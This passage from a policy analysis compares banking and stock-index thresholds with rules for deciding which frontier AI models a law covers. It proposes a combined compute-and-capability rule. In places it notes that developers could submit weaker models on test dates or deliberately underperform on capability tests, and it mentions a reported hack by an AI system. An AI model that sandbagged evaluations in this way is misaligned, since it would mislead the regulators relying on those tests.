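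Under a relative score, window dressing also affects banks that don't do it. If banks that make up half the sample cut their assets by 8%, the total falls from €100 trillion to €96 trillion, and a bank that keeps its €1.25 trillion rises from 125 points to 130, which makes it a G-SIB. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* makes the general point that window dressing by only a few banks can alter every bank's requirements and lead supervisors to identify the wrong ones. Under fixed coefficients, a bank that shrinks at year-end lowers only its own score.

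It is hard to prove that banks do this on purpose, because business also slows in late December for other reasons. Markets are quiet, and investors and tax authorities also look at year-end accounts. *Policy options for addressing window dressing in the G-SIB framework* (Torstensson and Welz, 2023) therefore treats seasonal patterns and window dressing together. Researchers have tried to separate the two by comparing G-SIBs with other banks, which face the same seasonal pressures but have less to gain from window dressing.

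*Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, a study by Pliszka and Schlam for Germany's central bank, found that G-SIBs cut certain exposures at year-end and rebuilt them in January, both roughly twice as strongly as other internationally active banks. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022), by Behn, Mangiante, Parisi and Wedow, reported similar findings. In the United States, the Federal Reserve economists Berry, Khan and Rezende found in 2020 that G-SIBs reduced the face value of their privately traded derivatives at year-end more than other banks did. Basel Committee research attributes about half of the year-end contraction in some activities to window dressing, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*.

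These comparisons are good evidence that the surcharge changes banks' behavior, but they don't show precisely how much. G-SIBs do more trading than smaller banks, and trading is easier to pause than lending, so some of the difference might exist without the surcharge. The Committee's estimate of one half implies that much of the contraction has other causes.

The remedy is to measure more often. The Basel Committee consulted on using averages of month-end, quarter-end or daily figures and preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. The Federal Reserve's 2026 proposal would require daily or monthly averages over the whole year for indicators now measured on a single date. The Federal Reserve also expects this to reduce the disruption that large banks can cause when they suddenly withdraw at year-end from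 the markets where financial firms borrow from one another.

AI developers cannot copy this trick exactly, because a model's training compute is a running total that nobody can reduce in December and restore in January. But if a rule ranked only models on sale on a certain date, a developer could do something similar by withdrawing a model the day before and bringing it back the day after. Counting any model offered during the year would prevent this. Capability tests are more vulnerable, because a company could submit a weaker version on the test date and restore the usual one later.

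The proposal would also make the steps in the American surcharge smaller. A bank whose score rises from 229 to 230 points now has to add half a percentage point of capital, although its risk has barely changed. Narrower bands would reduce the incentive to stay just below a threshold. AI laws that impose all their duties at one cutoff have a more extreme version of the same step.

### The ECB's top-three rule

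The ECB shares the supervision of banks with national authorities. It directly supervises the significant ones in the euro area and leaves the less significant ones to national supervisors, under rules it sets. Article 6(4) of the EU's 2013 regulation on bank supervision, Council Regulation 1024/2013, defines the difference. A bank is normally significant if it meets any of these criteria:

- Its assets exceed €30 billion.
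- Its assets exceed 20% of its country's gross domestic product, unless they are below €5 billion.
- The ECB confirms a national authority's view that the bank matters to the domestic economy, or decides that the bank's cross-border business is important enough.
- It has requested or received direct aid from the euro area's rescue funds.

The ECB must also supervise the three most significant banks in each participating country, unless particular circumstances justify an exception. This is a legal top-k rule with k = 3, and supervisors apply it by ranking banks by total assets.

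The rule makes no difference in Germany or France, where the three largest banks are far above €30 billion, but in a small country it can determine who supervises a bank. ABLV, a Latvian bank with less than €4 billion in assets, was under direct ECB supervision because it was among the three largest in Latvia. A German bank with €25 billion would normally be supervised by the national authority. In 2018 the ECB declared ABLV likely to fail, after the US Treasury accused the bank of laundering money and depositors withdrew their funds. ABLV was far too small to threaten the euro area, but it mattered in Latvia, and other countries had an interest in how strictly it was supervised.

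The legislators used a ranking to bring more banks under ECB supervision, whereas advocates of relative rules for AI mostly hope to limit the number of models covered. With 21 participating countries, the top-three rule guarantees places for at most 63 of the slightly more than 110 banks that the ECB directly supervises. The rest qualify under the other criteria. The €30 billion threshold has not changed since 2013, but the number of supervised banks has stayed close to the initial 120 or so, partly because banks merged. A fixed threshold can keep a supervisor's workload stable in an industry that grows slowly and consolidates.

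Under the ECB's 2014 regulation on bank supervision, a bank becomes significant as soon as it meets one criterion in a single year, but it returns to national supervision only after it has met none of them for three consecutive calendar years. The same period applies to a bank that drops out of its country's top three. This stops a bank with assets near €30 billion from changing supervisors every year, which would burden both the bank and the officials who have to learn its business.

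The delay means that the top-three rule can cover more than three banks. If a new bank entered a country's top three every year, about six could be under ECB supervision at once, three current members and three that had recently dropped out. Bank rankings rarely change that fast, but AI rankings do. Under the simplified model used earlier, about 13 new models enter the top ten each year. Covering each model for three years after it dropped out would raise the number covered from ten to about 49, while covering it for six months would raise the number to about 16 or 17.

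The exception for particular circumstances is narrow. Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, a German development bank with assets well above €30 billion, argued that its low risk made ECB supervision unnecessary. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in 2017 because the bank had not shown that national supervision would achieve the regulation's aims better, and the Court of Justice upheld the judgment in 2019. Similarly, the developer of a model above the EU AI Act's threshold has to prove that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

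### The Russell indices and their buffer

Stock indices, though not regulation, are the clearest case of a pure rank cutoff with a lot of money depending on it. The Russell 1000 contains roughly the 1,000 largest American companies by market value, and the Russell 2000 contains the next 2,000. The index provider redrew the lists once a year, in June, until 2025, and has redrawn them twice a year since 2026. Funds that track an index must then buy shares in the companies that join it and sell shares in those that leave.

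Before 2007 the line fell between the companies ranked 1,000 and 1,001. Companies in the middle of the ranking are close together in value, so ordinary price movements pushed many of them across the line each year, and some went back the next year. Each crossing cost the funds money, and other traders could often predict these moves and buy first.

Crossing the line between the Russell 1000 and the Russell 2000 also affected a company's share price. Both indices give larger companies more weight, so the company ranked 1,000 gets almost no weight in the Russell 1000, while the company ranked 1,001 is the largest in the Russell 2000 and gets a lot. *Regression Discontinuity and the Price Effects of Stock Market Indexing* (Chang, Hong and Liskovich, 2015) compared companies just on either side of the line. It found that joining the Russell 2000, the index of smaller companies, raised a company's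 share price by about 5% in June, and leaving it lowered the price. The companies were nearly identical in size, so the difference came from which index they were in.

In 2007 the index provider introduced a buffer, which it calls banding. It ranks all companies by size and calculates, for each one, the share of total market value held by smaller companies. A company stays in its current index unless that share is more than 2.5 percentage points past the share at the cutoff between the indexes. Suppose the companies below rank 1,000 account for 8% of total value. A member of the Russell 2000 then moves up only if the companies smaller than it account for more than 10.5%, and a member of the Russell 1000 moves down only if they account for less than 5.5%.

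Fewer companies have changed index since then, because those near rank 1,000 now tend to stay in the same one. A company that alternated between 5% above the line and 5% below it would have switched every year under the old rule but would never switch under the new one. The buffer doesn't prevent switches caused by a company's value doubling or halving.

A buffer also has two drawbacks. Membership now depends on history as well as size, so two companies with the same market value can be in different indices. The Russell 1000 also no longer has exactly 1,000 members, because the number of companies moving up may not equal the number moving down. A buffer therefore weakens the main attraction of a top-k rule, which is certainty about how many members it will cover.

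### Where AI developers differ from banks

The steady list of banks is weaker evidence for AI because banks' shares of the total change slowly. The Basel scores of the American G-SIBs moved by 3% in five years, whereas Grok 3 alone would have raised the cutoff of a compute margin about ninefold. The Basel sample is also so large that a bank with 4% of the total could shrink by a quarter and raise the others' scores by only about 1%. In the invented example, A accounts for 41% of all compute, and the release of K with 400 × 10^26 FLOP would multiply the total by about 4.3. The Federal Reserve thought that other banks' influence on the Basel score was reason enough to add a score with fixed coefficients, and AI developers would have much more reason to object to their rivals' influence.

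Supervisors can also see banks' figures. Large American banks must report the indicators in detail every quarter, auditors examine their accounts, and the Federal Reserve publishes the global totals every year. Supervisors in many countries collect and pool the data for these totals, and the 2026 list includes five Chinese banks. AI regulators have no such arrangement, so an American or European regulator could not count on receiving compute figures from China.

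The reason for ranking also differs. A bank's importance to the financial system depends largely on its relative size, so its share of the system is a sensible measure of the harm its failure would do. But a model that can help make a biological weapon is no less dangerous because other models are larger. The banking record is therefore a better guide to how to run a relative rule than to whether rank is the right measure of danger.

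The first calibration can go wrong. The Federal Reserve meant the funding score to make up 20% of the American total. When it chose the conversion factor in 2015, banks had only begun to collect the figures, and the quality of those figures varied. The funding score has made up about 30% ever since, and the Board did not propose a correction until 2026. An AI regulator would have to choose the width of a margin or the number k from its first, equally uneven reports. A poor initial choice would do less harm if the law set a date for recalculating the margin or k after a year or two of reporting.

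## Combining a relative rule with fixed limits

Bank supervisors seldom rely on rank alone. The ECB's top-three rule works alongside a €30 billion threshold, and national authorities can add a bank whose Basel score is too low to qualify. An AI law could similarly combine a relative rule with a floor and a backstop. The floor is an absolute level below which the relative rule covers no model. The backstop is an absolute level of capability above which the law covers a model no matter how far it trails the leader. These limits correct the worst errors of a pure ranking, but the list of covered models would grow as more models pass the backstop, which supporters of relative rules hoped to avoid.

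### The combined formula

A simple version is:

covered if C ≥ max(F, R/10), or if S ≥ D

C is the model's training compute, R is the compute of the largest model to date, and S is the model's score on a test. F is the floor and D is the backstop, unrelated to the invented models F and D. The relative cutoff, max(F, R/10), is the larger of F and R/10, so it rises with R but never falls below the floor.

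The table shows the rule applied to the ten invented models, with a floor of 10^26 FLOP and a backstop at a score of 85. Model K has 200 × 10^26 FLOP and a score of 94.

| | Before K | After K |
|---|---|---|
| Relative cutoff (10^26 FLOP) | 5 | 20 |
| Models above the cutoff | A to E | K, A, B, C |
| Models scoring at least 85 | A, B, C, D, G | K, A, B, C, D, G |
| Models covered | A to E, G | K, A, B, C, D, G |
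| Developers covered | 5 | 4 |

The margin alone would never cover G, and it would drop D when K appeared. The backstop covers both, and only E, which scored 80, drops off the list. The list would be the same even with the 400 × 10^26 FLOP version of K, because A, B and C also score above 85.

### What the floor does

The floor makes no difference in this example, since a tenth of the largest run exceeds 10^26 FLOP both times. It could matter today, because the largest known run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the relative cutoff at 5 × 10^25. A floor of 10^26 would override that cutoff, and the compute part of the rule would work exactly like the American threshold until somebody trained a model with more than 10^27 FLOP.

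EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026 to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. Sacks said the cutoff was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models and could burden smaller developers and favor richer ones. A compute floor, below which models are exempt, addresses that complaint. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested a blanket exemption below about 10^26 FLOP, which then cost roughly $100 million or more, so that small and academic developers would be certain they were exempt.

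A floor is also useful if a law ranks each category of model separately. Without one, the largest music generator would be regulated as a frontier model even if it were tiny.

But a compute floor does not exempt a large but harmless leader. In the earlier case where only a score of 95 or more is dangerous, A to E would all be above the floor and have duties. A floor on test scores could exempt them. The test-score floor would have to be well below the suspected danger line, because tests miss some abilities.

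The floor in the formula limits only the relative part, so the backstop would still cover a model trained with 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP that scored 87. A legislature could make the floor override the backstop too, which would give universities complete certainty but leave small dangerous models unsupervised.

### What the backstop requires

In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require more legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A backstop would put that legislation in place before such models appear.

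The backstop has to use a test, because developers can reach high capability with little training compute. Besides the methods already described, *Beyond Training* (2026) cites reusing parts of existing models and expanding an existing model. None of the threshold laws it compares bases a duty on the compute a model uses when it answers. A law with a backstop should therefore specify how much compute a model may use in the test. If G scored 86 with an hour of computing per question and 79 with a minute, its status would depend on the amount allowed. The safest amount is the most a determined attacker could afford.

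A backstop differs from the more common use of compute as an initial filter, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also suggests if lawmakers set compute thresholds at all. Arnold and Bernardo want to pair compute thresholds with capability thresholds, which track risk more closely. If a model has to pass both tests before duties apply, a rule requiring a tenth of the leader's compute and a score of 85 would cover models A to D but miss G. Under the combined formula, passing either test is enough.

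Somebody therefore has to test models below the compute cutoff, or nobody will learn that G scores 86. A law could require a short test of every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In this example, testers would have to examine all ten models to find the one dangerous model that the margin misses.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise a more serious objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*: a law that applies only to models with dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for those abilities or disclose them. Compulsory testing by outsiders would reduce this problem. A 2026 California law begins to build the capacity for such testing by setting up a framework for independent organizations to assess models.

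Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training. The compute part of the formula can impose early duties on the largest models, but the developer of a model like G would have none until a test showed what the model could do. Even so, Ball and Ramakrishnan think it might be reasonable to regulate developers whose models clearly show highly dangerous abilities, if legislators draft the rule cautiously.

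### The number starts to grow again

With the backstop, the number of covered models is no longer fixed, because every developer that keeps improving eventually passes the backstop. Suppose each of the ten invented models has one successor a year, with four times the compute and a score six points higher on a scale with no maximum. The table shows how many new models each rule would cover.

| Rule | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
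|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one order of magnitude of the largest | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Combined rule | 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The combined rule delays the growth by a couple of years but eventually covers all ten new models, as the fixed threshold does. If a score of 85 means that a model can help make a biological weapon, this is the right result, because there are then ten such models. The number of covered models would stay at six if defenses improved fast enough for the regulator to raise the backstop by six points a year.

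The list could grow faster than in this example. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by only a few months, so many developers might pass a backstop within a year of the first developer to do so.

A legislature can therefore keep the number of covered models constant or cover every dangerous model, but it cannot guarantee both. It can still keep the regulator's workload nearly constant by giving developers of covered models different duties. Every developer with a model above the backstop could have to protect the model's parameters and report incidents, while officials thoroughly examined only the three leading developers. In the invented example, developers 1, 2 and 3 have the highest-scoring models both before and after K's release.

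Kumar and Manning suggest something similar for fixed thresholds. Governments could impose lighter burdens on less risky models and hire more staff as the list grows. Their median forecast implies 17 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and 34 in 2028. If a full examination took 20 staff-weeks, examining them all would take 340 staff-weeks in 2026 and 680 in 2028. If officials fully examined only five a year and spent one week on the file of each of the others, the total would be 112 staff-weeks in 2026 and 129 in 2028. But officials would have to pick the right five. Ranking by size would send G to the one-week review, so ranking by harmful abilities would work better.

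### Entering and leaving

Stock indices use a buffer to stop companies from repeatedly moving in and out of the index. AI models have less need for a buffer if the law measures from the largest model to date, because the cutoff then never falls, and a model that has dropped out of the margin returns only if its developer trains it further. A developer can still leave and return, as developer 4 would in the 16 months after the release of the larger K. A law could avoid this by keeping a developer under supervision until 18 months after its last model qualified.

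Test scores can also vary from one test to the next. If G scored 86 and then 84, the duties that apply to it should not lapse. The law could start covering a model when it scores 85 and stop only if its score fell below 80, or if officials raised the backstop because defenses had improved.

These protections make the list longer. Under the simplified assumptions used earlier, a margin of one order of magnitude covers about 12 models at a time. A buffer that releases models only at 1.5 orders of magnitude would double that to about 24. Guaranteeing each model at least a year under supervision would raise the number from 12 to only about 17, but it would not keep older models on the list when the leader makes a large jump.

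Arnold and Bernardo also suggest that a regulator could exempt a model that has not materially contributed to a particular risk after months of use, or that people have stopped using. This would suit closed models better than open-weight ones, because nobody can tell how people use downloaded copies.

If the regulator published R/10 once a year on a fixed date, companies would have longer to plan than if it published the figure every six months. Under the earlier assumptions, the rule would cover about 24 new models a year with an annual figure, compared with 21 or 22 with a half-yearly one. The regulator could publish the tests and the backstop score on the same date.

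Counting by developer prevents variants from inflating the list, and it would do the same under a top-k rule. If developer 1 released five fine-tuned versions of K, all six models would be above both cutoffs, but one audit of the company would cover them all.

### Models outside the definition

Any definition will miss some dangerous models, so a law also needs a way to find them. Developers below both cutoffs could file a one-page report on their compute and test results, and officials could check a random sample. If they checked one in five each year, the fine for hiding a high score would have to exceed $10 million to deter a developer that could save $2 million by doing so.

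Duties to report incidents could apply to everyone, since they require little of a developer until something goes wrong. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hack by OpenAI's AI. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had proposed the broader SB 1047, called this a mistake.

California may go further. That November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training, development and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. If every company had to meet such standards, less would depend on the definition of a frontier model. But testing at every stage would cost small companies much more than a one-page report, which would again be a reason to set a floor.

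### A threshold that falls by formula

The falling threshold that Anderljung and colleagues considered is a different response to models that become dangerous with less compute. They compared it to the inflation adjustments in American law but did not specify a formula. One possibility is:

F(t) = F(0) × m(t) / m(0)

Here F(t) is the threshold at time t, and m(t) is the least compute with which any model has reached a chosen score by then. Suppose that when the law took effect, the least compute any model had used to score 85 was 20 × 10^26 FLOP, and the legislature set the threshold at that figure. When G reached the score with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would fall tenfold and the rule would cover A to G, including E and F, which used more compute than G but scored below 85.

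*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI development, also recommends adjusting a compute threshold with capability tests. It argues that tests are unsuitable as the main trigger for a pause because some risks are unknown, but that test results can show how far the threshold should move as algorithms improve. It does not specify which tests to use.

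A falling threshold makes the list grow faster than a fixed one. Under Kumar and Manning's assumptions, the number of new models covered each year would rise by nine annually with a fixed threshold. If the threshold halved every nine months, in line with past gains in efficiency, that number would rise by about 15 annually.

A threshold tied to the most efficient model also gives developers less notice than a margin does, because a rival's efficient model would lower the threshold and could bring a developer under the rule halfway through a training run. One distilled model could lower the threshold for everyone, although most developers could not train an equally capable model from scratch with so little compute. The backstop avoids this by testing each model instead of inferring its abilities from the most efficient one.

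### Leaving the updates to an agency

An agency can respond to changes that no formula anticipates, but legislators often hesitate to let one update a definition. The final version of SB 1047 allowed no updates to its definition except for inflation, according to Arnold and Bernardo. The California legislature also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions in SB 53, as one of several changes to address opponents' concerns, according to an Assembly committee analysis.

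SB 53 instead relies on the yearly review described earlier, and the first report is due by 1 January 2027. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must follow any definition in federal law as far as it is consistent with the purposes of the state law. If Congress adopted a fixed threshold, the department would have less room to recommend a relative one.

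Arnold and Bernardo list three common worries about agency updates: the rules may change suddenly, the agency may extend the law too far, and officials may lack the necessary knowledge. The combined formula reduces the first two worries because updating the compute cutoff takes little judgment. Officials must still decide which score is dangerous, and that decision takes the most expertise.

### Covering large developers instead of models

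Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to companies. In their sample text, a covered developer is one that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier and expect this group to change more slowly than the list of leading models.

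Their main argument is that many dangers come from how a company operates. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that a foreign government wants to steal, or overlook an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below a compute threshold. A law that applies to the company can address all of these without requiring officials to decide when a modified model counts as new. The company could report important new capabilities at regular intervals, and separately before any major decision likely to increase the risk.

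Companies might try to evade a spending threshold by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that in areas such as banking, courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one company, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that they have no very good answer to dangerous models from smaller companies. If a manageable number of firms behind the frontier made such models, separate rules for those firms might work. If the ability spread widely, they would favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, because restrictions on possessing and using models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. In the invented example, if only developers 1 to 4 spent more than $1 billion, the law would cover A to F and I but not G.

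SB 53 combines its compute threshold with a $500 million revenue test, which the legislature had earlier considered setting at $100 million. Developers with less revenue must still publish basic information about models above the compute threshold, as Lawfare explains. The Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025 that outside analysts counted only a few models above that threshold. Carnegie's later report *Trust but Verify* (2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

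Revenue is an imperfect guide to AI development. *More on SB 53* objects that the law counts a company's total revenue, so a retailer that trained one large model could have heavier duties than a specialized laboratory with a better one. Built In's *Will California’s New AI Law Lead to National Standards — or Chaos?* adds that frontier-level compute is becoming easier for capable small companies to get, and warns that they may take risks the law does not control. Spending on AI research is a better measure, since a startup with little revenue can spend billions of dollars from investors. A capability backstop could be added to either test and would cover G regardless of what its developer earned or spent.

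### How the rules compare

The combined rule is more complicated than any of its parts. Lawmakers have to set a floor, a margin, a test with a backstop score, exit conditions and a publication date, and companies can lobby over each. For a law that only requires developers to notify the government, a simple compute threshold may be good enough. The extra parts are easier to justify when a law imposes heavy duties.

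| Rule | Steady numbers | Coverage of dangerous models | Advance notice | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Poor: more developers pass it every year | Fair: misses efficient models | Good: developers need only their own figures | Fair: distillation can avoid it |
| Fixed threshold with lighter lower tiers | Fair: the list grows, but the heavy work need not | Fair: misses the same efficient models | Good for the threshold, less so for the tiers | Fair: developers may aim for a lower tier |
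| Compute margin | Fair: steady on average, but one large run can shrink the list | Poor: drops dangerous models as the leader grows | Fair: good only if officials publish the cutoff | Fair: a hidden run distorts the cutoff |
| Top k by capability | Good: always k models at a time | Poor: ignores danger below place k | Poor: depends on rivals' scores | Poor: developers can underperform or add variants |
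| Combined rule | Fair: grows as followers pass the backstop | Good: covers trailing models if the tests work | Fair: scores come only after training starts | Fair: a large model cannot escape by scoring low |
| Decaying compute threshold | Poor: grows faster than under a fixed threshold | Fair: follows efficiency but not individual abilities | Fair: a rival's efficient model can lower it | Fair: distillation can distort it |
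| Updates by an agency | Fair: depends on timely decisions | Fair: officials can respond to new dangers, but often late | Fair: good only with scheduled reviews | Fair: officials can close loopholes, but companies can lobby them |
| Large-developer test | Good: few companies spend enough, though more will | Poor: misses small companies | Good: companies know their own finances | Good: common-control rules catch most splitting |
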